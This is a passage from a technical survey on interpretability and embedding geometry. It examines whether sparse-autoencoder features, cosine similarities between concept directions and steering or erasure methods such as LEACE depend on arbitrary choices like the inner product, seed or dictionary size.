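Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns a different basis for that subspace. To see whether this could happen, they generated artificial data from 80 directions in general position and 20 directions that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered nearly all of the 80, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. One would expect this from the uniqueness theorem, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

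The artificial case is much more extreme than the GPT-2 case, where the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Developers can make dictionaries more reproducible, but each method has a cost or an assumption:

- Using an L1 penalty instead of TopK reduced the unstable share to 0.3% at a similar level of sparsity, but the share of variance explained fell from 89% to 83%.
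- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the new dictionary briefly. It reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary one, but required training several autoencoders first.
- *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two trained autoencoders have nearly the same directions and activations, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small and certain other conditions hold. One condition is that the activations are the least-squares solution for the chosen directions, which again depends on an inner product.

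All of these measure agreement between runs that use the same metric. A feature could reappear in all 96 runs because they share a Euclidean loss, and disappear under a different loss.

### Larger dictionaries

The number of features is another choice that the data don't determine. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. They used autoencoders of different sizes to test for completeness and indivisibility.

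To test for completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some were near-duplicates of features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. On a layer of GPT-2 Small, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had no close counterpart in a 768-feature one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

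Training a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because sparsity favours features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A six-feature dictionary needs two features to represent a blue square, while a nine-feature dictionary can have a feature for each combination and needs only one. In the first small model, the story about the French queen has the embedding (2, 1). Separate feminine and French features describe it with activations of 2 and 1, which total 3. A "feminine and French" feature would have an activation of 2.24. The combined feature has a lower L1 penalty under every inner product, because one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together. Fixing the metric therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

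To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 dictionary directions. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. The features that summed to the direction for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. This is good evidence that many features can be broken down further. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and its own features depend on its size in the same way.

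Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows the dictionary to have more entries than there are true features, but it then guarantees recovery of fewer features. Suppose there are 100 true features, ten are active at a time, and each appears in exactly two combinations. If the dictionary has 110 entries, the theorem guarantees recovery of only 90 of the true features.

### "This feature exists in the model"

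Suppose an analyst finds a dictionary feature that is active on texts about deception and reports that the model has a deception feature. If the claim means that a readout distinguishes those texts from others, or that adding the direction makes the model more deceptive, the analyst can test it directly. The result doesn't depend on whether another dictionary would have contained the feature.

The report may instead mean that deception is one of the basic parts from which the model builds its internal vectors. This needs much more evidence, because changing the seed, size or metric could replace the feature with two narrower ones or a mixture. A plausible label adds little evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and automated tests still gave many features good interpretability scores. Few of those features reappeared across seeds,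 so reproducibility is a better check, although it doesn't test for dependence on the metric.

Claims that a feature is absent are even weaker. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A dictionary that misses interpretable features found with another seed cannot support such a guarantee.

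Paulo and Belrose nevertheless defend sparse autoencoders as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A description can be useful without being unique, just as a company can correctly break down its spending by department or by type of expense. This is a good defence of using a dictionary to find a bias or suggest an experiment, where the result can be checked independently, but it doesn't justify treating the dictionary's entries as the model's own units.

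### Maps of dictionary features

Some researchers also study how the features are arranged. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for parallelograms among the dictionary directions of Gemma-2-2B, like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen, but found mostly noise. It then found that irrelevant properties such as word length were distorting the shapes in the model's internal vectors, and that removing the directions for those properties made the parallelograms much clearer. Removing a direction amounts to giving it a length of zero, so the result depended on which differences the researchers decided to ignore.

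An invertible linear map preserves parallelograms formed by internal vectors, but not necessarily those formed by dictionary directions. Sparse autoencoders conventionally scale each dictionary direction to length one. After a map stretches the directions, restoring them to length one generally requires a different factor for each, which breaks the parallelogram.

Li and colleagues also found that features tend to point in similar directions if they are active in the same passages. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, form a cluster. The agreement between clusters based on cosines and clusters based on activity was 954 standard deviations above chance. This is strong evidence of structure in those weights, but stretching the space could change the cosines without changing when any feature is active. A second test, in which a linear classifier predicted a feature's activity cluster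 from its direction, is less sensitive to the metric because invertible maps preserve linear separability. It still depends partly on the metric because the directions have a fixed length.

Cosines between directions in a trained model can still predict how it responds to steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions for contrasts such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly in two Llama models, without using a dictionary. When they steered a word along one direction, the model's judgement of it on another changed more if the cosine between the two directions was larger. They did not test whether an inner product other than the ordinary dot product would predict these side effects better.

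## What do cosines and right angles between concept directions show?

Researchers often take a high cosine between two word vectors to mean that the words have similar meanings, and a right angle between two concept directions to mean that the model keeps the concepts separate. A model's outputs alone don't justify either conclusion, because two models with the same outputs can have gender and language directions that are 90 degrees apart in one and 45 degrees apart in the other. However, a trained network's architecture and training history could determine the angle even when its outputs don't.

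### Training objectives that leave cosines open

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe, which preceded today's language models, learn one vector for each word and another for each context. Their training objectives depend only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) compares the changes to the vectors that preserve such an objective with those that preserve scores on the usual tests of word vectors.

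Word vectors and context vectors have the same freedom as embeddings and unembeddings, so an invertible map can change them without affecting the fit to the training text. Tests of word vectors use cosines, for example to check whether words that people rate as similar have high cosines. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. In d dimensions, this leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to alter the cosines without altering the fit, or 45,149 when d = 300.

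Some researchers were already using this freedom to improve their test scores. They used a classical method that factorises a table of word counts, and raised the size of each dimension to an adjustable power. Every power fits the table equally well. Carrington and colleagues point out that this power is only one of the many parameters available to adjust, and for some settings arbitrary rescalings scored even better. A higher score on a similarity test may therefore reflect which of the equivalent solutions the researchers happened to pick.

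Carrington and colleagues suggest requiring the word vectors to be white, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. They acknowledge that this choice is mathematically natural but may not give the best scores. They also suggest choosing the matrix that best fits human ratings instead. The cosines would then match human ratings partly because the researcher had fitted them to such ratings.

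Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed a case in which the penalty used in training decides whether the cosines are arbitrary. They studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for every user and every item, such as a film, and predict interest from the dot product. Let X be the table of which users chose which items, B the item vectors and XA the user vectors, and let ‖M‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Developers commonly minimise one of two objectives:

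‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Suppose we triple the first coordinate of every item vector and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by three. The product ABᵀ doesn't change, so neither does the first objective. But two films whose vectors were (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, now have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The opposite change would give them a cosine of −0.8. Steck and colleagues show that when there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes all the item vectors perpendicular, so that by cosine each item is similar only to itself.

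The second objective rules this out. Let a be the sum of the squared first coordinates of the user vectors, and b the same sum for the item vectors. Multiplying the users' first coordinates by t and dividing the items' by t changes the first coordinate's part of the penalty from a + b to t²a + b/t², which is smallest when t⁴ = b/a. For example, if a = 1 and b = 16, t = 2 reduces it from 17 to 8. Once the two sums are equal, any further rescaling increases the penalty. A similar calculation for general invertible matrices leaves only rotations and reflections, so the second objective determines every cosine.

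Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable rescalings under the first objective gave very different patterns of cosines, and the second objective gave another. They compared the patterns by eye. They leave open whether the unique cosines of the second objective are the best measure of similarity, and they cite experiments in which the first objective predicted new data better.

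Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective causes the problem, not cosines. Keeping every vector at length one during training rules out rescalings that would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because they already reflect an arbitrary scaling from training.

The reply works for large and varied collections of vectors, but Bouhsine claims to prove more, overlooking that stretching one coordinate can compensate for shrinking another. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length one and are at right angles. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one but are 60 degrees apart. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, so determining it takes at least that many vectors of known length. In 768 dimensions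 that is 295,296, far more than the 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, though a collection of text embeddings could be that large.

### Same predictions, different neighbours

Cain measured how much function-preserving changes can alter the cosines in trained networks, using the digit classifier mentioned earlier and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

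| Network | Mean change in cosine | Overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.133 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, with one direction stretched 20 times as much as another | 0.081 | 0.63 |

The overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 entries, so the proportion of neighbours replaced was closer to 16% than to the roughly 28% that Cain infers. Under the stronger change in the last row, 37% of the inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

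The size of these effects depends on the matrices Cain chose. A rotation would have left every cosine unchanged, and a more extreme matrix would have changed them more. The experiments confirm that predictions don't determine cosines, but they don't measure how much cosines vary between networks trained in the ordinary way.

Canonical correlation is unchanged by every invertible map, but centred kernel alignment is not, although Cain groups the two together. The four unembeddings of the first small model and those of the second have a canonical correlation of 1 but a centred kernel alignment of 3/√14, or about 0.80.

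*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) respects this distinction. It uses centred kernel alignment and neighbour overlap to compare the geometry of two models, and separately tests whether a probe trained on one model works on the other. The researchers took four pairs of language models, each a base model and a version trained further to reason, then trained all eight to compare texts. The reasoning training had changed which texts were close neighbours, and the later training did not reverse this. Yet the average scores within each pair differed by at most 0.67 points on three benchmarks, so models with different neighbourhoods can evidently do a task about equally well.

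### What normalisation fixes

Cain acknowledges that normalisation layers may restrict the allowed changes in a transformer. In many language models, the layer that rescales vectors to a fixed length is root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation Q doesn't affect lengths, so it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after normalising:

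RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses this identity to rotate the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) notes that the token embeddings, all the layers and the output must share the same rotation, because every layer adds its result to the same stream.

A matrix A that stretches some directions more than others doesn't satisfy the identity. RMSNorm(Ax) divides Ax by a multiple of the length of Ax, but A RMSNorm(x) divides Ax by the same multiple of the length of x. The two agree up to a constant only if A changes all lengths by the same factor. The matrix that turns the first small model into the second preserves the lengths of the two texts' embeddings, (2, 1) and (0, 1). But it turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), which is 41% longer, so no single correction in the next layer would work for every text.

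Many such layers multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain. Unequal gains don't commute with rotations, so Ashkboos and colleagues move the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) instead leaves the gains in place, which restricts the allowed changes to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs.

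LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so not every rotation is allowed. One can also move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, using a formula in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). This leaves an RMSNorm.

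There is a good reason to prefer the dot product in the residual stream, because the network uses it to compute the lengths of vectors, and the lengths of all vectors in a space determine the angles between them. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats cosines between hidden vectors as invariants. Cain denies that they are, but the networks in Cain's experiments had no normalisation between the altered layer and the classifier. However, *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* also recommends whitening each layer before comparing training runs, which changes those cosines because whitening isn't a rotation.

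Analysts who compare unembeddings still have to choose whether to include the gains. Suppose the last normalisation layer of the first small model has a gain of 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The arrow from king to reine is (1, 1) and the arrow from roi to queen is (1, −1), so they are at right angles. Moving the gains into the unembeddings changes the arrows to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. The network computes the same thing either way. Including the gains is better justified, because the embeddings then all have the same length, but someone who reads the unembeddings straight from the file will get the version without them.

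### Inside an attention head

As noted earlier, an attention head's scores stay the same if an invertible matrix Λ multiplies every query q and its inverse transpose multiplies every key k:

(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·(ΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk) = q·k.

The head can absorb both changes into the matrices that produce its queries and keys. Nothing in this formula requires Λ to preserve lengths.

The rotations that record word order, called rotary position encoding, remove much of this freedom. They turn each pair of coordinates through an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. For two tokens at a distance τ, the score becomes q·(R(τ)k), where R(τ) turns each pair by τ times its speed. Yao and colleagues work out which changes preserve this score. If Λ multiplies the queries and Λ′ the keys, then

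ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ)

must hold for every distance τ. At distance zero, R(τ) changes nothing, so Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ. Substituting this gives R(τ)Λ⁻ᵀ = Λ⁻ᵀR(τ), which means that Λ⁻ᵀ must commute with all the rotations. If the pairs turn at different speeds, a matrix that commutes with every R(τ) can't mix them. Within each pair it can only rotate and rescale. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

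Rescaling a head's keys and queries can change the cosines between keys without changing the attention scores. Suppose a head has two pairs of coordinates and two keys at right angles, (1, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0). The query (2, 0, 1, 0) gives them scores of 4 and 3 at distance zero. Doubling the first pair in every key and halving it in every query changes the keys to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, −1, 0), and the query to (1, 0, 1, 0). The scores are still 4 and 3, but the cosine between the keys rises from 0 to 0.51.

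The vectors that a head passes on, called values, aren't subject to the rotary restriction. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates them and compensates in the head's output matrix, and the same algebra works for any invertible matrix. Cosines between two keys or two values in a head therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model has. Changing coordinates inside the head doesn't affect which directions in the residual stream it reads from, so an analyst can still study those directions.

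### Angles that come from training

Although the architecture permits many sets of weights, training may favour one of them. Developers commonly use *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights and acts much like a penalty on their squares. In an attention head, multiplying the key weights for one rotary pair by t and dividing the query weights by t changes the penalty to t²a + b/t², as in the recommender system. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of weights are balanced, so weight decay could fix the relative scale of the pairs. It doesn't favour any particular rotation. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) is speculative, but it is right that rotations don't change the penalty.

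Suppose a developer penalises the squared lengths of the small models' two embeddings and four unembeddings, and can also shift all the unembeddings by the same vector. With the best shift, the penalty is 8 in the first model and 9 in the second. The minimum among all models with the same outputs is about 6.3. In a model that reaches this minimum, the inner product of two differences u and v between unembeddings is proportional to u·(Mv), where u and v are written in the first model's coordinates and M has rows (6, 2) and (2, 4). The directions for gender and language then have a cosine of 2/√24, or about 0.41, so they are about 66 degrees apart.

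The angle depends on which texts the developer includes. The only text here that favours feminine words also favours French ones. If we add a story about a French king, with the embedding (−2, 1) in the first model, the two directions are at right angles at the minimum. The meanings of the four words and the log-ratios for the original texts stay the same. These figures are only illustrative, because in real language models weight decay acts on weights instead of embeddings, and normalisation already constrains the last layer. But they show that an angle can be unique and still depend on which concepts occur together in the training data.

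Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that gradient descent gives the dot product a special status. In their simplified account of language, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each context settles some of them and leaves the others open. If a context settles that the next word is feminine, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" upwards.

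Let v be the readout for queen against king, and u the displacement from a masculine context to a feminine one. Training pushes u·v up. If the loss is e^(−u·v), each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. So u + v grows, u − v shrinks, and the two vectors end up pointing the same way. For example, if u starts at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1), both turn towards (1, 1). Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this for many pairs of tokens that differ in one concept, assuming that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In their result, the readouts become parallel to one another and to the displacement.

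This argument favours the first small model over the second. In both models, the displacement that changes only the language is (0, 1). The language readout is also (0, 1) in the first model, but in the second it is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the displacement. This preference comes from the dot product built into gradient descent, since training in stretched coordinates would move the vectors differently.

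Jiang and colleagues prove that if learning the value of one concept gives the model no information about another, the product of the first concept's displacement and the second concept's readout is zero. This result is invariant because it pairs a displacement with a readout. Concluding that the two readouts are at right angles also requires replacing the first concept's displacement with its readout, which is valid only if gradient descent has aligned that displacement and readout.

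In simulations with three to seven concepts, training aligned the readouts and displacements for each concept. The cosines among readouts, among displacements and between the two were all between 0.97 and 1.00 on average. These averages cover 100 runs for the smallest cases and 10 for the largest, so they don't depend on one lucky initialization. But the directions for different concepts ended up nearly at right angles even when the concepts were statistically related. In this model of language, a right angle between two directions is poor evidence that the concepts are unrelated.

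Jiang and colleagues then examined LLaMA-2-7B. For each of four language pairs, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of sentences and their translations. They compared each average with readouts for 27 concepts, which they built from pairs of tokens. The average difference between French and Spanish sentences had higher cosines with the readouts for related language concepts than with the others. Readouts built from different token pairs for the same concept also tended to align, while readouts for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

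The match between displacements and readouts is the most informative of these results, because the outputs don't require their cosine to be high. It supports the claim that training gives the dot product some significance. But the cosines were lower than in the simulations, and the experiment covered only one model and didn't test whether another inner product would match them better. The theorem covers only part of the training problem, and Jiang and colleagues note that its conditions can fail in real language models.

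Later work suggests that training often stops short of perfect alignment. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a simple linear network exactly. The network receives data about objects with a shape and a colour. The directions from circle to square for red objects and for blue objects are parallel if colour makes no difference to how the network represents shape. Let r be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour relative to shape alone, measured in the inputs, and s the same ratio in the targets. The cosine between the two directions ends at

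(1 − √(rs)) / (1 + √(rs)).

If r and s are both 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. In this analysis, greater depth raises the cosine, and the scale of the starting weights limits how high training can raise it. Yang and colleagues also trained a deep image network in which the cosine rose and fell before settling well below 1. So the angles that training produces depend on the data, the task and the design of the network.

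### When most vectors point the same way

A set of vectors is *anisotropic* if it spreads out much more in some directions than in others. This can make every cosine misleadingly high. Suppose two texts have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, even though their second coordinates are opposite. If we divide the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10, the model's outputs stay the same but the cosine falls to 0. With a factor of 100, it falls to −0.98.

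Cain cites Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that a few dominant directions strongly influence cosines between the word vectors that language models compute in context. The vectors in Cain's digit classifier were also highly anisotropic, with variances ranging from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening them would stretch the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest, more than twice the ratio in the last row of the table above.

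Subtracting the average vector or whitening can make cosines better at telling texts apart, but both depend on the texts used to compute the averages. RMSNorm rules out stretches, which settles the cosine in the network's own coordinates (0.98 in the example), but doesn't make that cosine a sensible measure of how similar the two texts are.

### From an angle to a meaning

Even if the angle between two concept directions is the same in every permitted version of a network, we still need evidence that it reflects how the concepts are related in meaning. Bouhsine writes that "every metric is a geometric hypothesis", and we can test such a hypothesis by checking what the cosines computed with that metric predict.

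Yang and colleagues give the example of a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, with weights equal to the difference between the two averages. Its error rate on blue objects depends on the cosine between the red and blue directions for shape. If the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles is four times the standard deviation along the probe's weights, the predicted error is about 2% at a cosine of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.

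The probe, however, uses a displacement as its weights, which assumes the dot product. If it used the Fisher discriminant instead, and red and blue objects had the same covariance matrix Σ, its error on blue objects would depend on the cosine under the inner product u·(Σ⁻¹v). No invertible map changes that cosine, because Σ changes along with the vectors. The same two shape directions can therefore have two different cosines, each of which predicts the error of a different probe.

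A right angle between two concept directions is evidence only when compared with a baseline. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B. Almost any two directions chosen independently are therefore nearly perpendicular. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that near-orthogonality can arise in this way, or from whitening, without reflecting anything about concepts. A low cosine would be surprising only if there were some other reason to expect a high one.

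Random directions are an imperfect baseline too, because drawing them evenly from all directions assumes an inner product. In an anisotropic space, differences between real vectors tend to lie in the few directions with high variance and have larger cosines than evenly drawn directions. A fairer baseline would pair the same words at random, so that "king" might go with "reine" or with an unrelated word. If the gender direction is closer to perpendicular to the language direction than these shuffled directions are, the difference needs an explanation.

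Repeating the measurement across training runs would also test whether the angle is specific to one set of weights. Researchers can compare the cosines from each run without first aligning the vectors. Jiang and colleagues did this with many simulated runs of a toy problem, but their LLaMA-2 results come from a single trained model. An angle that recurs across runs could still result from a shared design, dataset or optimiser rather than from what the concepts mean. Varying the dataset would help to distinguish these explanations, since the French king example shows that an angle can depend on the mix of texts.

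Interventions can test whether the angle matters for behaviour. At the last layer, adding a gender displacement changes the log-ratio of "roi" to "king" by the displacement's product with the language readout, so a cosine between two readouts or two displacements adds nothing to the prediction. In earlier layers, later processing makes the side effects of a change harder to predict, and a cosine could be useful. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that cosines predicted such side effects in two Llama models, which is the right kind of evidence. To show that the dot product in particular explains this success, the experimenters would also have to compute the cosines under at least one rival inner product, such as the one obtained by whitening, and compare the predictions on concepts that they had not used to choose the inner product.

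## Can steering and erasure experiments settle which direction is the concept's?

Steering and erasure experiments might show which direction stands for gender even if cosines and probes can't, but only if they rule out other directions. In a steering experiment, researchers add a vector to a model's internal vectors and find that the continuations become more feminine. In an erasure experiment, they remove the vector and find that the model no longer prefers "queen" to "king". Either result shows only that the vector affects the output, but researchers often conclude that they have found the direction for the concept.

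### Adding a vector and removing one

An analyst who already has a displacement can add it without using an inner product. In the first small model, adding (1, 0) to the embedding of the story about the French queen turns (2, 1) into (3, 1). The same displacement in the second model is (1, −1), which turns (2, −1) into (3, −2). The logits of king, queen, roi and reine are then 0, 3, 1 and 4 in both models.

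The size of the steering step can make the result depend on the metric again. Yao and colleagues compare two popular steering methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and Activation Addition. Only the first rescales its vectors to similar lengths for different behaviours, so the same coefficient can produce different displacements. If we rescale the gender displacement to length one, it stays (1, 0) in the first small model but shrinks to (0.71, −0.71) in the second, where it raises the log-ratio of queen to king by only 0.71. Stating the steering strength as a change in a log-ratio avoids this problem.

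Removing a direction d usually means orthogonal projection. From each vector h, the analyst subtracts the multiple of d that leaves a vector at right angles to d:

h − d (d·h)/(d·d).

Both dot products here are between two vectors of the same kind, so the result depends on the inner product. In the first model, removing (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), and queen and king become equally likely. In the second, the same procedure removes (1, −1) from (2, −1) and leaves (0.5, 0.5), so the log-ratio of queen to king is still 0.5. An experimenter would report that the preference for "queen" had disappeared in the first model but that a quarter of it remained in the second.

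The second experimenter subtracts the wrong amount. The recipe uses (1, −1) as a readout, and in that model (1, −1) is twice the gender readout (1, 0) minus the language readout (1, 1). The amount of gender the experimenter removes therefore depends partly on how French the text is. After the second text, with the embedding (0, 1), "king" and "queen" were originally equally likely. This embedding also ends up at (0.5, 0.5), so removing "gender" has made "queen" more likely than "king".

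Yao and colleagues criticise a well-known study that added an averaged difference vector in one experiment, projected it out in another, and took the success of both as evidence for a single direction. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depends only on the line through it and on the inner product.

### Naming a direction and a readout

The two small models agree if the analyst specifies both the direction d to remove and a readout w that measures how much of it is present. The formula becomes

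h − d (w·h)/(w·d),

where w·d must not be zero. A change of coordinates multiplies h and d by A and w by A⁻ᵀ. The two dot products keep their values, so the whole result is multiplied by A, as it should be.

The readout for gender is (1, 0) in both models, and it gives the story a value of 2. In the first model, we subtract 2 × (1, 0) from (2, 1), which leaves (0, 1). In the second, we subtract 2 × (1, −1) from (2, −1), which also leaves (0, 1). The change of coordinates sends (0, 1) to itself, so the two results are equivalent, and queen and king are equally likely in both models.

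This operation is an *oblique projection*. Orthogonal projection is the special case in which the analyst uses the direction itself as the readout. When normalisation allows only rotations, as in the residual stream of many models, orthogonal projection has the same effect in every permitted version of the model. But its readout could still mix gender with language, as it does in the second small model.

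### Choosing the readout from data

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derive a readout from data. They aim to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the vectors as little as possible. They say that vectors *linearly guard* a concept if no linear classifier can predict it better than one that ignores the vectors, and they prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector.

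An eraser made of a matrix and a constant must therefore send δ, the difference between the averages of two classes, to zero. Many erasers do so, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, W is a whitening matrix and P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened difference Wδ. The method whitens a vector, finds the part that lies along the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

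r(h) = h − δ (w·(h − μ))/(w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. This is the oblique projection from above, with the difference between the averages as the direction and the Fisher discriminant as the readout. Both transform correctly, so LEACE has the same effect in the two small models.

Belrose and colleagues claim that this one eraser makes the smallest average squared change under every inner product. They are right, which is surprising because orthogonal projection depends so much on the inner product. Any rival eraser that also sends δ to zero differs from LEACE by a matrix D with Dδ = 0 (and perhaps by a constant, which only adds to the change). The change that LEACE makes to a vector is proportional to w·(h − μ), whose covariance with D(h − μ) is DΣw = Dδ = 0. The two are therefore uncorrelated, so the rival's average squared change equals that of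 LEACE plus the average squared length of D(h − μ), which is never negative under any inner product. The solution is unique if the vectors vary in every direction.

An eraser can change the vectors less on average than orthogonal projection does. Orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point at right angles to the direction, but another eraser may move the vectors to a different line or subspace that is closer to them on average. For example, suppose four texts have the embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first small model. When we erase gender in the second model, the average squared length of the change is 2 with LEACE and 2.5 with orthogonal projection, even when we measure both with the dot product.

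The theorem requires the same inner product for every text. Belrose and colleagues suggest that this inner product could approximate a measure of how much the outputs change, such as the KL divergence. But the best approximation to the KL divergence differs from text to text, because a given displacement changes the probabilities more after some texts than after others. The theorem therefore doesn't show that LEACE changes the outputs least.

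LEACE also depends on the choice of texts. The four texts above are balanced, so δ is (2, 0) in the first model, and LEACE turns the story's embedding (2, 1) into (0, 1). If three quarters of the feminine texts were French and three quarters of the masculine ones were English, the difference between the averages would be (2, 1), and LEACE would turn the story's embedding into (0, 0). This would remove the preference for "roi" over "king" as well as the preference for "queen". The two small models agree with each other in both cases, but the analyst's sample determines what counts as gender.

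Even in a single sample, the guarantee applies only to the texts as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from guarding a concept within each category of a task. For example, feminine and masculine texts could have equal averages overall but different averages among the French texts, where a linear classifier could still detect gender.

### Erasers that remove the same concept

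Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a common test cannot distinguish between erasure projections that send exactly the same directions to zero. The test trains a linear classifier on the projected vectors without a regularization penalty. An invertible map relates the vectors from any two such projections, so if the best classifier is unique, it makes the same predictions for both.

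A language model's own output layer does not adapt in this way. In the second small model, orthogonal projection and LEACE both prevent linear classifiers trained on the four balanced texts from detecting gender. But after orthogonal projection, the existing unembeddings still give "queen" a higher score than "king" after French texts, and a lower one after English texts.

Holstege and colleagues measured such differences in three Llama models. They gave the models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes about professions but keep factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They compared LEACE with SAL, which projects orthogonally, and with their own method, SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance between the vectors and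 a second label, here the factual information. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit increase in a score for factual masculinity multiplies the odds of "he" against "she".

| Model | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

All three methods reduced the corresponding factor for stereotypes from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88, where 1 would mean no influence. They therefore removed the stereotype about equally well, but their effects on the factual information differed by a factor of 3.8 to 6.9, depending on the model. Preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee preserving behaviour, since SPLICE made two of the models rely more on the factual information than before.

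The choice of eraser also affects estimates of how much a model relies on a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing the same number of random directions made no difference. They conclude that using SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

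That conclusion is reasonable, but the LEACE figure may be too high as well, because erasing the difference between averages can also remove correlated information. Nor is the comparison a clean test of oblique against orthogonal projection. The version of SAL lacked the constant that keeps the average vector in place. Where LEACE would have increased the total variance of the vectors, the researchers blended it with an orthogonal projection. Total variance depends on the dot product, so the blend does too.

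In BERT, even the layer at which parts of speech seemed most important depended on the erasure method. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights, removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Do many steering vectors have the same effect?

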